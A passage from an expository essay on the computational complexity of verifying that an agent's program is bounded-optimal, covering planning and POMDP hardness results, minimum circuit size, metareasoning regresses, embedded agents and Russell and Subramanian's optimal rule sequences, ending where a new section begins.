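Finding a best program, verifying that a given program is best and finding one that is nearly best are different problems. Suppose an agent scores 1 for printing the prime factors of a certain long number and 0 otherwise. Finding the best program may be hard, because nobody knows a fast general way to factor long numbers on an ordinary computer. But it is easy to verify that a program is optimal if it prints the right factors, because no program can score more than 1. By contrast, when F is unsatisfiable in the formula task, the passing program is easy to write, but its author might never be able to confirm that it is the best.

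In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study two further problems closely related to verification. The first is to decide whether a given plan reaches a goal with probability greater than some threshold. The second is to decide whether any plan of a limited size does. To verify that a plan is optimal, one can solve the second problem using the plan's own probability of success as the threshold. The plan is optimal exactly if the answer is no, because then no other plan has a higher probability of success.

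They prove that the second problem is NP-complete even for a fixed sequence of actions in an environment with a modest number of states. The proof uses a formula with n variables and m clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions on the variables to hold. The environment picks a clause at random. The actions then set the variables one at a time, and the environment checks whether any setting satisfies that clause. A fixed sequence of actions succeeds with certainty only if it satisfies every clause. The environment needs 2m(n + 1) + 3 states, which is about 81,000 for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

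The task is hard because a fixed sequence of actions has to work for every clause the environment might choose. It would be easy if the plan could respond to the choice, since it could then set one variable to suit that clause. The table gives more of the results that Littman and colleagues prove or cite. A *looping plan* is a small program that can respond to the state of the environment and repeat its steps. A *compact description* specifies the environment by rules for its variables instead of listing every state.

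| Plans allowed | Scoring a plan, states listed | Does a good enough plan exist, states listed | Scoring a plan, compact description | Does a good enough plan exist, compact description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences of limited size | in P | NP-complete | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Looping plans of limited size | in P | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Plans of any size | – | P-complete | – | EXP-complete |

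PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. NP^PP contains problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a method for PP. Both classes are within PSPACE. EXP contains the problems that a machine can decide in exponential time. P is known to be smaller than EXP, so the EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP.

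Limiting the size of plans makes the problem harder when all the states are listed. An unlimited plan can then be a table with the best action for each state, which can be calculated efficiently, but a small plan may not have room for the table, and choosing what to leave out is hard. The limit makes the problem easier when the environment is described compactly, because the table may then be exponentially large. An agent on a fixed machine always has this limit, so verifying that its program is bounded-optimal can be harder than working out what a perfectly rational agent would do.

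### Agents that see only part of their environment

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the environment moves at random between finitely many states, and the agent's observations reveal only part of the current state. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if such a task never ends and the agent can remember everything it has observed, no program can decide in general whether some plan achieves a given value.

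Limiting the agent's memory makes the question decidable. A *controller* is a program with a fixed number of internal states. Each state selects an action, and the program moves between states according to what it observes. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) review how hard it is to choose a controller in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. For deterministic controllers of limited size, deciding whether one of them reaches a target score is in NP, because one can guess a controller and score it by solving linear equations. The problem is NP-hard even if the controller can see the environment's whole state.

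Vlassis and colleagues study controllers with no memory or observations. Such a *blind* controller chooses every action at random, with the same probabilities each time. They prove that finding the best blind controller is NP-hard. Without random choices, the controller would have to repeat a single action, and one could find the best controller by trying each action in turn.

Their proof uses a network in which each point is linked to three others. At each step, the controller chooses a point to move to and incurs a penalty if it chooses its current point or one linked to it. If it chooses at random, with equal probability, among k points with no links between them, it is penalized only when it chooses the same point twice in a row, which happens 1/k of the time. A theorem by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that penalties are least frequent when the controller does this with the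 largest possible set of unlinked points. The lowest penalty rate is therefore 1 divided by the size of that set, which is NP-hard to determine.

Comparing values exactly is also a problem here. In another task that they construct, the costs c_1, ..., c_n are whole numbers, and the best controller has an expected cost of

(√c_1 + √c_2 + ... + √c_n)² / (n(n + ε))

where ε is a number that depends on how much the task discounts later costs. To decide whether any controller meets a certain target, one has to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. One can always do this by calculating enough decimal places, but nobody has proved that a reasonable number of places is always enough, and it is not even known whether the problem is in NP. A proof that choosing a blind controller is in NP would therefore settle questions that have been open since the 1970s.

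Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard in general. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reproduces a table of earlier results on how well an efficient method can approximate the best policy. If a policy depends only on the latest observation, an efficient method with guaranteed accuracy exists only if P equals NP. If it may depend on everything observed during a limited number of steps, such a method exists only if P equals PSPACE. Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to approximate the best randomized controller.

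### Small programs and circuits

Limited program memory raises the question of whether any program that fits can do the task well. Ker-I Ko studied a version of this question in 1991. Given a list of inputs with the correct yes-or-no answers, is there a program of size s that gives all these answers within t steps? Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which are translations between problems that may use coin flips.

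His theorem is close to a statement about bounded optimality. An agent receives n bits and has to predict one more, and a known random process generates the examples. Hirahara considers two cases:

- Some program of size s runs in polynomial time and always predicts correctly.
- Every program of size up to s · n^ε, however long it runs, is right with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is any positive constant, and ε shrinks very slowly as n grows. It is NP-hard to tell these cases apart.

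Consider a program that ignores its input and always gives the more common answer, so it is right at least half the time. In the first case, another program that fits is always right, while in the second case, no program that fits can do noticeably better than this one. The two cases are hard to tell apart only when the constant program is right about half the time, because if it scored higher, we would know that the first case holds. So unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently, no efficient method can always tell whether this program is almost the best its machine can run or only half as good as the best.

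In the first case, the bit to predict is a linear function of the input, so one can find a rule that predicts it correctly by solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether the rule fits into a program of size s.

The *Minimum Circuit Size Problem* is a similar problem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The task is to decide, from a complete table of a function's outputs, whether some circuit of at most a given size computes the function. The problem is in NP, because a small enough circuit is a certificate. It is outside P if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and are essential to much of cryptography. But Goldberg and colleagues note that researchers have tried since at least the 1970s to prove it NP-hard, without success. Hirahara mentions a report that Leonid Levin delayed publishing his founding work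 on NP-completeness because he hoped to include this problem.

Researchers have proved more about variants of this problem. Hirahara showed that it is NP-hard under randomized reductions if the table may leave some outputs unspecified. In that case it is NP-hard even to estimate the smallest size to within a factor of (log N)^ε, where N is the length of the table and ε is now a small constant. Huang, Ilango and Ren (2023), in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Meta-Complexity*, use cryptographic constructions to prove nearly the strongest possible results of this kind for some related problems. Goldberg and colleagues study a version in which a circuit generates the table's entries in a scrambled order, and prove that this version is NP-hard if two plausible conjectures are true.

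Glinskih and Riazanov (2024) list several other hardness results for restricted circuits in *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard*. With a complete table, the problem is NP-hard for circuits that combine several "and" conditions with a single "or". For general formulas, the known hardness result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time. Under the same assumption, Glinskih and Riazanov prove that the problem with an incomplete table is hard for *branching programs*, which are like flowcharts that test one input bit at a time.

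Running time for all of these problems is measured relative to the length of the table, which doubles with every additional input bit. If the input is a formula instead, it may be exponentially shorter than its table, and the problem seems to get harder. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of at most a given size is complete, under Turing reductions, for Σ₂. This is the class of problems that involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every case, which here means a small formula that agrees with the original on every input. If NP differs from coNP, Σ₂ is strictly larger than NP, and even a correct small formula may have no short proof that it is equivalent to the original.

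### Automata and sets of heuristics

Game theorists have also studied optimal programs of limited size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian describe Abraham Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. They consider this "essentially a bounded optimality result", because each automaton in the equilibrium is the best of its size against the other.

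Calculating the best response to one known automaton is easy if the response can be any size. The opponent's current state determines how it will react to any future moves, so one can work out the best action for each state. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that the calculation is also efficient for any fixed number of opponents, but becomes hard if that number can grow. Ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that limiting the number of states in the response makes the problem NP-complete even against a single opponent, just as limiting the size of a plan makes planning harder.

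An agent might also have to choose which heuristics to store. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each of which handles certain situations, and the agent has room for 20. There are about 3 × 10^41 possible sets. Choosing the set that handles the most situations is NP-hard, and verifying that a given set is the best is coNP-hard. Iris van Rooij, Todd Wareham and colleagues have proved that the problem remains intractable in more detailed models of how people could acquire heuristics that suit their environment.

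Approximation does help in this simple version. An agent can start with the heuristic that handles the most situations, then repeatedly add the one that handles the most remaining situations. The resulting set always handles at least 63% as many situations as the best set. The agent could therefore prove that its heuristics are at least 63% as good as the best possible, even if it couldn't find out whether they are the best.

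### A claimed trilemma for finite hardware

In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify a single finite system but argues that this isn't enough for AI safety. He claims that no verifier for self-improving AI systems can be *sound* (certifying only safe systems), *complete* (certifying all safe systems), and *tractable* (running in polynomial time) at once. His argument is about safety, which leaves the question of whether it also applies to optimality.

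For a fixed finite system, he argues that the worst-case specifications are PSPACE-hard to check, which is similar to the result for A_x with s bits of memory. If P differs from PSPACE, no checker can be sound, complete and tractable for all these agents. The formula task leads to the same conclusion about optimality if P differs from NP. So there is a trilemma for optimality too, but it follows directly from the definition of hardness and doesn't add another obstacle.

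Gumbau Mezquita also claims that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure that takes less than exponential time. This doesn't follow, because the assumption doesn't rule out a procedure that takes n^(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential.

The other half of his argument is about all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine x, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run in which x halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if x halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure if and only if x never halts. A program that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure could therefore be used to list every machine that never halts,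 which no program can do.

But Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of the finite structures considered, and an agent verifying itself has only one machine to consider. Even a manufacturer considering every machine up to some fixed size has only finitely many to check. Gumbau Mezquita considers all finite structures because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. However, an agent that rewrites its program on fixed hardware changes only the contents of its memory, which has finitely many possible states. The theorem would matter only if the agent could add hardware without limit.

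He uses chess as an example, and claims that finding an efficient algorithm to supervise chess is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. That question is about boards of growing size, so it doesn't determine how hard chess is on the standard 8×8 board. Checkers on boards of growing size is EXP-complete and therefore provably intractable, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that ordinary checkers is a draw with perfect play.

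An agent can also avoid the trilemma by giving up completeness, since it needs a certificate only for its own program.

### Typical tasks and typical programs

Worst-case results are about the hardest members of a family, and typical members may be much easier. This is often true of satisfiability, where modern solvers routinely handle formulas with far too many variables for exhaustive search. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about Pythagorean triples by using a solver to prove that a formula with several thousand variables is unsatisfiable. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far less than a list of all the assignments would. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random problems from PP behaved much like random problems from NP, which suggests that similar methods might work for planning under uncertainty.

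It is less clear what a typical program would be. Most programs for the chess computer never make a legal move, so a checker that always answered "not optimal" would be right about nearly all of them. But that checker would not help the agent judge a program that somebody has spent years improving. The agent needs a checker that works on very good programs, and for these it may be hard both to find a better program and to prove that none exists.

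Some tasks are also hard in the typical case if cryptography is secure. A *pseudorandom generator* G turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient method can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose that G turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings, and generate a task as follows:

1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, choose a random seed and let y be the string that G produces from it. If it lands tails, let y be 256 random bits.
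2. Give the agent 1 for printing a seed from which G produces y, 0.5 for passing, and 0 for anything else.

If the coin lands heads, passing is not optimal, because a program could print the seed. If it lands tails, passing is almost certainly optimal, since at most one in 2^128 strings of this length has a seed. A method that could usually tell whether passing is optimal could therefore distinguish G's output from random strings. If G is secure, no efficient method can do much better than guessing.

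Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, prove a more general connection between cryptography and the search for small programs. They consider estimating the length of the shortest program that correctly predicts most of a set of random examples. The required accuracy depends on a number ℓ, which measures how much extra information a program would need to generate the examples. Estimating the length to within a certain constant times ℓ is hard on average, for some efficiently generated collection of tasks, if and only if one-way functions exist. For a factor slightly smaller than ℓ, it is hard on average if and only if some problem in NP is.

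So if cryptography is secure, it is easy to generate tasks for which nobody can efficiently estimate how small a good program could be, even in typical cases. But these tasks are built to hide information, and chess against grandmasters may not resemble them. No known theorem shows that verifying a good chess program for the 8-megabyte computer must be infeasible, although nobody knows a feasible way to do it.

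## What the check costs the agent that runs it

Even a feasible check takes time and memory, which the agent may need for its task. Russell and Subramanian analyse a kind of task that is simple enough to put numbers on this. It consists of separate episodes, each of which ends when the agent acts. For an automated mail sorter, an episode begins when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends the letter to a bin. The agent chooses its action by running a *rule*, which takes a known time t and recommends an action with a known expected reward q. If every second of delay costs the same amount c, as it roughly does for someone who keeps a taxi waiting, the episode is worth

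q − ct

Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs only the rule for which this is highest. The table uses three rules from one of their examples and assumes a time penalty of 0.02 per second.

| Rule | Expected reward | Value without a check | Value with a 3-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5-second rule | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 7-second rule | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

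The best program runs the 7-second rule and scores 0.56. If it also spends three seconds per episode confirming that no other program does better, it scores 0.50 and is no longer optimal.

As in the button task with a penalty for delay, waiting for the check's answer makes the program suboptimal. This is true of any self-check that causes a penalized delay, because the check gives the same answer in every episode. A designer could therefore remove the check, write its answer into the program, and get a program that takes the same actions sooner.

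This argument doesn't apply to checks on the outside world. Suppose the 7-second rule has an expected reward of 0.7 in half of the possible environments and only 0.4 in the other half, where the 5-second rule is better. In a single episode, always using the 7-second rule is worth 0.41 on average, and always using the 5-second rule is worth 0.40. A program that spends three seconds identifying its environment and then uses the better rule is worth 0.42. The designer can't write the better rule into the program in advance, because it differs between environments.

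### When a check pays for itself

An agent may need only one check for many episodes. Suppose that it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is running the 5-second rule, and that otherwise it is running the 7-second rule. A 3-second check would reveal which, and the agent could then switch at no further cost. Switching would gain 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16 per episode, so the expected gain from checking is 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 per episode. The check costs 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Over N episodes, it is worthwhile if

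0.0016 × N > 0.06

which is true once N reaches 38. An hour-long check would cost 72 at the same rate, and would need more than 45,000 episodes to pay for itself. (Russell and Subramanian point out that a fixed cost per second is realistic only for fairly short times, because utility has a finite range.)

This calculation is consistent with the earlier argument. If the agent was already running the 7-second rule, the check loses 0.06 in total however many episodes follow, and a program without the check would have done better. But the agent doesn't know that when it decides whether to check. The 1% measures the agent's uncertainty about its own program, while V(l, M, E) is an average over environments for a fixed program. A check can be a sensible precaution for an agent even though the bounded-optimal program wouldn't include it.

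### Idle time and checks before deployment

A mail sorter may have to wait for the next letter. If it runs the check only while it waits, and can stop as soon as a letter arrives, the check doesn't delay sorting and is worth running if there is any chance of an improvement. But spare time and memory are also what an agent needs to contradict its checker, as described earlier.

Waiting can also leave the agent worse off. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) treats thinking as an action during which the agent does nothing else while the world keeps changing. A drone must use power to stay in place while it thinks, or it will drift. A Mars rover that plans for too long may still be in the open when a sandstorm arrives. An agent may therefore lose more by running a check at some times than at others.

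The checking program also takes up memory, even when it isn't running. Suppose the three rules are neural networks whose running time is proportional to their size, and the 7-second network just fills the machine's memory. If the checking program needs two-sevenths of that memory, the largest rule that still fits is the 5-second one. The agent then loses 0.16 in every episode, even if it runs the check only when it has nothing else to do.

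The agent can avoid this by checking itself before it starts work and then deleting the checker. This leaves all its memory free for the task, so the check doesn't reduce its utility, provided the preparation doesn't affect utility either. In the Gödel machine, by contrast, the time spent searching for proofs is part of the machine's lifetime. An agent that deletes its checker has to prove that the program remaining after the deletion is optimal. It could keep a short note that it passed, but the note would be reliable only while its program, machine and task stayed the same. To check again, it would have to keep or reload the checker.

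### Deciding how to decide

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, the agent above had to estimate its chance of improving and multiply a few numbers. This also takes time, so the agent might ask whether the calculation was worth doing, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on. If each question takes a tenth as long as the one before, starting from the 3-second check, the total cost is still less than 0.07, and the agent breaks even after 42 episodes instead of 38. If every question takes as long as the check, the agent never finishes.

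Good's type II rationality runs into this problem. Russell and Subramanian interpret it using two machines, one that carries out computations about the task and another that chooses which computations to carry out. In chess, a computation might explore the consequences of a particular move. A type II rational program would carry out the series of explorations that leads to the best move, out of all the series that finish within the time limit. But finding that series could take much longer than the time limit. Good proposed a fairly simple way of choosing what to explore, which was nearly practical but, in Russell and Subramanian's view, far from optimal.

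Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, argues that this kind of regress can make it irrational to optimise. He notes that some infinite regresses cause no problem. In game theory, for example, the players may all know the rules, know that they all know them, and so on forever, without contradiction. He calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, every level recommends the same decision.

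To show that it may not be harmless, he adapts a model that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm chooses how much to produce. At the first level, it looks for the rule that gives the most profitable output for each wage rate. But the firm also has to pay programmers to work out its output, so at the second level it looks for the rule with the highest profit after subtracting their wages. Finding that rule has its own cost, which the firm takes into account only at the third level, because no level includes the cost of its own calculations.

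Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it can lead to more different decisions. A constant rule, which always gives the same output, is then cheaper than one that adjusts output to the wage. So at the second level, the firm does better to use the constant rule that gives the best output for the current wage. But this means using a different constant rule for each wage, and a method for choosing among them is itself a rule that can lead to many decisions. At the third level, the firm replaces this method with a cheaper one for the same reason, and the regress continues without end unless the same output was best at every wage to begin with.

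This is weaker than it may sound, because if all constant rules cost the same, the firm produces the same amount at every level and only its method of choosing that amount keeps changing. The constant rule also costs little only because the model doesn't yet include the cost of finding out which constant rule to use. Similarly, an agent could skip the computation for a self-check if it already knew the correct verdict.

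Mongin says that his conclusion depends on the model's assumptions and is an argument, not an impossibility theorem. He also describes a routine that avoids the regress by optimising up to some fixed level and accepting the result at every level above it. The routine may be very inefficient, but it always stops. An agent that followed it could decide once whether to check itself and not reconsider. It would then have a workable policy for checking, but would not have shown that the policy was optimal.

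### Lipman's fixed point

The 1% chance in the example concerns a fact that already follows from the agent's program and task. Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow such probabilities, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that, according to the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

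Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, models an agent that has to compute to learn some logical facts. In one of his examples, the agent can take 100 dollars or choose a second option, which pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman treats both answers as possible states of the world, although one of them is logically impossible. The agent can rule out the impossible state by computing.

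The agent now has more than the original two options, since it could test the number before choosing. But it may not know how long the test will take or whether its calculator can handle the number. That uncertainty creates further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and the agent may be uncertain about those too. Lipman asks whether this expansion ever ends. He looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set.

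Lipman constructs it in levels. Level 0 contains the original actions, and each later level adds the procedures that can resolve uncertainty about the options on the levels below. Combining all the finite levels is generally not enough. For example, a procedure might start with a computation from level 1, continue with one from level 2, and so on for as long as necessary. It draws on every finite level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond them, using the infinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually stops producing new options. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can use, although the limit may be infinite.

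The agent doesn't have to think through all these levels. Lipman, as the theorist, goes through them to describe fully the agent's options and how good each one seems to the agent. He argues that, given this description, the agent must choose the option that seems best, since nothing else could explain its choice. A theorist can therefore describe an agent as having limited rationality and still assume that it chooses the option it considers best.

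This answers the objection that such a description is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice is the best one. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and says that they may be seriously wrong, so an agent with a bad program could satisfy his model if the program seemed best to it. His proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point for a particular agent.

Lipman also remarks that no procedure in his model can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent never resolves all of its uncertainty. This resembles the limits on self-verification but has a different source. Lipman assumes that new procedures always bring new uncertainty, which the agent can investigate only with higher-level procedures. This assumption is plausible for a long and unfamiliar computation, but it isn't true of every procedure. An agent that knew exactly how long its check would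 take and what the check could establish would violate it.

On a real machine, the construction needs only finitely many levels if every option has to be a program in L_M. There are finitely many such programs, so the set of options must eventually stop growing. For the 8-megabyte chess computer, however, this guarantees only that the regress of options ends within 2^(2^26) levels.

### Choosing what to compute

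An agent with several possible computations has to choose among them, a problem researchers call *metareasoning*. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that three basic versions of this problem are hard.

In one version, the agent divides its time between problems. A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each city. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the most it can save in five hours is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. A sixth hour would change the whole plan, because the company should then spend all six on the remaining city and save 4. Deciding whether some division of the time reaches a target saving is NP-complete. It is easy if each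 additional hour on a city always saves less than the hour before, but that condition fails for the many algorithms that need a set-up period before they produce any improvement.

An agent may also have to choose which actions to evaluate. In one example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all. It has five hours to test the sites, but the silver test takes three hours and the other two take two hours each, so it can't run all three. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Deciding which test an optimal plan could start with is NP-hard, even if each action needs at most one test and each test has only two outcomes.

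In the remaining version, the agent has to identify the state of the world with a limited number of questions. This is PSPACE-hard in general, because a good plan has to include a next question for every possible series of answers.

An agent that wants to check itself with as little computation as possible may face problems like these. It might have several proof methods and not know which will work, or many parts of its program to examine and time for only a few. Conitzer and Sandholm's results make it unlikely that an agent can always find the best way to use its checking time before that time runs out. But the results concern worst cases, and a rule for choosing computations can still be useful if it takes little computation to apply. Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard their results as an argument against metareasoning.

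Lin proves that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning, but only for an agent that has one planning algorithm and chooses between running it for another step and acting on the plan it has so far. The proof's method is to run the algorithm to the end, record every step, and then work out when the agent should have stopped. An agent that used this method would already have done all the planning it was trying to avoid.

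Lin therefore turns to approximations. At each step, the agent estimates how much one more step of planning would improve its plan, and plans further if the improvement is worth the delay. This worked well in experiments on several artificial problems. But the estimate leaves out any benefit from planning beyond the next step. An agent that used it to decide whether to check itself might never start a check that produced nothing until its last step, even if finishing the check would be well worth the time.

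### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising over programs instead of deliberations. In the example with three rules, a designer compares the values 0.16, 0.40 and 0.56 and installs the 7-second rule, so the agent never has to make the comparison. If a program does include some metareasoning, its value reflects the time the metareasoning takes and the better decisions that result. A program that would have done better without its metareasoning isn't bounded-optimal, so there is no separate question of whether the metareasoning was worthwhile.

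The designer may face their own regress in deciding how long to spend on the design, but that effort doesn't count against the agent.

Even when an agent learns or rewrites itself, someone wrote its initial program, including the instructions for learning or rewriting. V(l, M, E) measures how well that initial program does over the whole task. Learning may be part of the best program, just as spending three seconds finding out about the environment was best in the earlier example. This answers part of the objection that such an agent has no separate designer.

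The objection is stronger for verification because an agent that is unsure about its next version has to check it on the same machine that does its work, so every second spent checking reduces its utility. Russell and Subramanian's definition specifies which initial program would handle this best, but it doesn't give the agent a faster way to find out whether it has that program.

### Agents that their environment computes

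The definitions so far keep the agent's machine separate from its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation. Its environment can read and change the agent's program and memory, and it also runs the agent's computations. The environment therefore determines how much computing the agent gets, and there is no separate time limit.

Let π_1 be the agent's initial program and π_t its state at time t. The value of a history up to time t − 1 is

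V(π_1 ... π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 ... π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π_1 ... π_t) + V(π_1 ... π_t)]

with the sum taken over all possible next states π_t. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π_t after that history, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a certain length, which represents how much code its programmers are willing to write.

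Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it receives a reward of 1 at each step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square from outside and destroy the heart. If the agent checked its own program, the check would run in the same grid, and gliders would keep approaching in the meantime. The formula already accounts for this risk, because a program that checked itself for too long would tend to lose its heart sooner.

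In this setting, an agent's calculation of the effects of its actions also changes the environment. Orseau and Ring define the value of every initial program and select the one with the highest value, without trying to specify how an agent should handle this self-reference. The best agent therefore reasons about itself exactly as much as is useful, which may be not at all.

But somebody still has to find that program. Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are part of the environment, so their computing also uses its resources. The formula requires a good description of ρ. For the real world, that would mean a model of the universe, and they acknowledge that we know very little about this.

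The meaning of self-verification also becomes less clear. Orseau and Ring observe that the boundary between the agent and its environment may blur or disappear soon after they start to interact, so there may be no definite answer to which hardware is the agent's. The environment can also rewrite the agent at any time, so by the time the agent proves that its program is optimal, it may no longer be running that program.

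## Cases in which a program can be verified as exactly optimal

For some machines and tasks, people have proved that a particular program is exactly optimal. Each proof depends on restricting either which programs are compared or how they compute, so that one argument or computer search can cover all of them. The optimal program is often too simple to carry out the verification itself.

### Agents that run a fixed sequence of rules

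The mail sorter in the last section had three rules to choose from, each with a known expected reward q and running time t. Russell and Subramanian let a program be any sequence of such rules, which the machine runs in order on the same input. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action that the best finished rule recommends.

With a fixed deadline, the optimal program is the single rule with the highest reward q among those that finish in time. If the three rules earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, the 5-second rule is optimal for a deadline of 6 seconds and the 7-second rule for a deadline of 8. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the payoff by a fixed amount c, the optimal program is the single rule with the highest q − ct, where t is the time the rule takes. In both cases the agent can find the optimal rule by going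 through the list once.

Longer sequences become useful when nobody knows when the deadline will come. The 7-second rule is the best of the three if there is time for it, but it leaves the agent with nothing if the deadline comes after 6 seconds. Suppose that a signal announces the deadline when it arrives, as the next letter does for a mail sorter, and that the agent can then act at once. Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t, and let T_i be the time at which the i-th rule in the sequence finishes. If the rules are in order of increasing quality, the value of the sequence is

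V = Σ (q_i − q_(i−1)) · (1 − P(T_i)), with q_0 = 0

Each rule adds the amount by which it improves on the rule before it, multiplied by the probability that it finishes before the deadline.

Only sequences of increasing quality need to be compared, because deleting a rule that comes after a better one loses nothing and lets any later rules finish sooner. Three rules can form 16 sequences without repetition, including the empty one, and eight of them are in increasing order of quality. The table gives the values of these eight when the deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

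| Rules in the sequence | Finishing times in seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| 2-second | 2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second | 5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second | 7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, 5-second | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, 7-second | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| 5-second, 7-second | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, 5-second, 7-second | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four sequences share the highest value, 0.25. Two of them end with the 7-second rule, which makes no difference because the deadline always comes before it finishes. Of the other two, one runs only the 5-second rule, which leaves the agent with nothing half the time. The other runs the 2-second rule first, which reduces that risk to 20% but delays the 5-second rule by two seconds, and the gain and loss happen to cancel. An agent that runs any of the four could verify that its sequence is optimal by calculating eight numbers.

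With 40 rules there are about a trillion increasing sequences, so Russell and Subramanian use *dynamic programming*, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. Number the rules in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence in which rule i comes last and finishes at time t. Then

S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) · (1 − P(t)) ]

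where k = 0 stands for having no earlier rule. The table of values has n rows, one for each rule, and L columns, where L is the total running time of all the rules. Filling in an entry means comparing up to n possible predecessors. The method therefore takes O(n²L) steps, which means at most some constant times n²L.

L can be very large even when the list of rules is short, so this is not a polynomial-time method. Some kinds of deadline make the columns for time unnecessary. If the deadline follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it interrupts a rule doesn't depend on how long the agent has already been running, and O(n²) steps are enough. O(n²) steps are also enough if the deadline is equally likely at any time in an interval longer than L. If the interval is shorter, as in the example, the best sequence may leave out the highest-quality rule, and the method takes O(n³) steps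 because it must try every possible last rule.

John Binder showed in 1994 that if an agent can learn about the deadline only by querying P(t) at one time after another, any method it uses needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian have no proof that the problem itself is hard.

They tested their method on a simulated mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40. A network that ran for time t sorted a letter correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), and a further rule could send a letter to the reject bin at once. Letters arrived at random. The sorter did best at about six letters per minute, where the optimal sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Running a short network before a long one reduced the number of rejected letters. In another test, letters arrived 20 seconds apart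 on average, and the optimal sequence did about equally well however much the gaps varied.

The program is exactly optimal only because programs are restricted to sequences of rules from the list. The proof doesn't cover a better network that isn't on the list, or a program in which one network uses another's intermediate results. The rewards, running times and deadline distribution also have to be right. An agent could estimate them from experience, but then it could verify only that its program was approximately optimal.

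For the 40 networks L is 820, so filling in the table takes about 1.3 million steps, or a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor. But the machine in the model can't do this calculation, because it runs only sequences of decision rules and a dynamic program isn't one, so a designer has to run it on another computer. With a general-purpose processor, the sorter could do the calculation, but it could then also run programs that aren't sequences of rules, and the proof wouldn't show that the best sequence beats those. The agent could verify itself only if this processor could check the program but couldn't be used to sort letters.

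### Verifying how long a program takes

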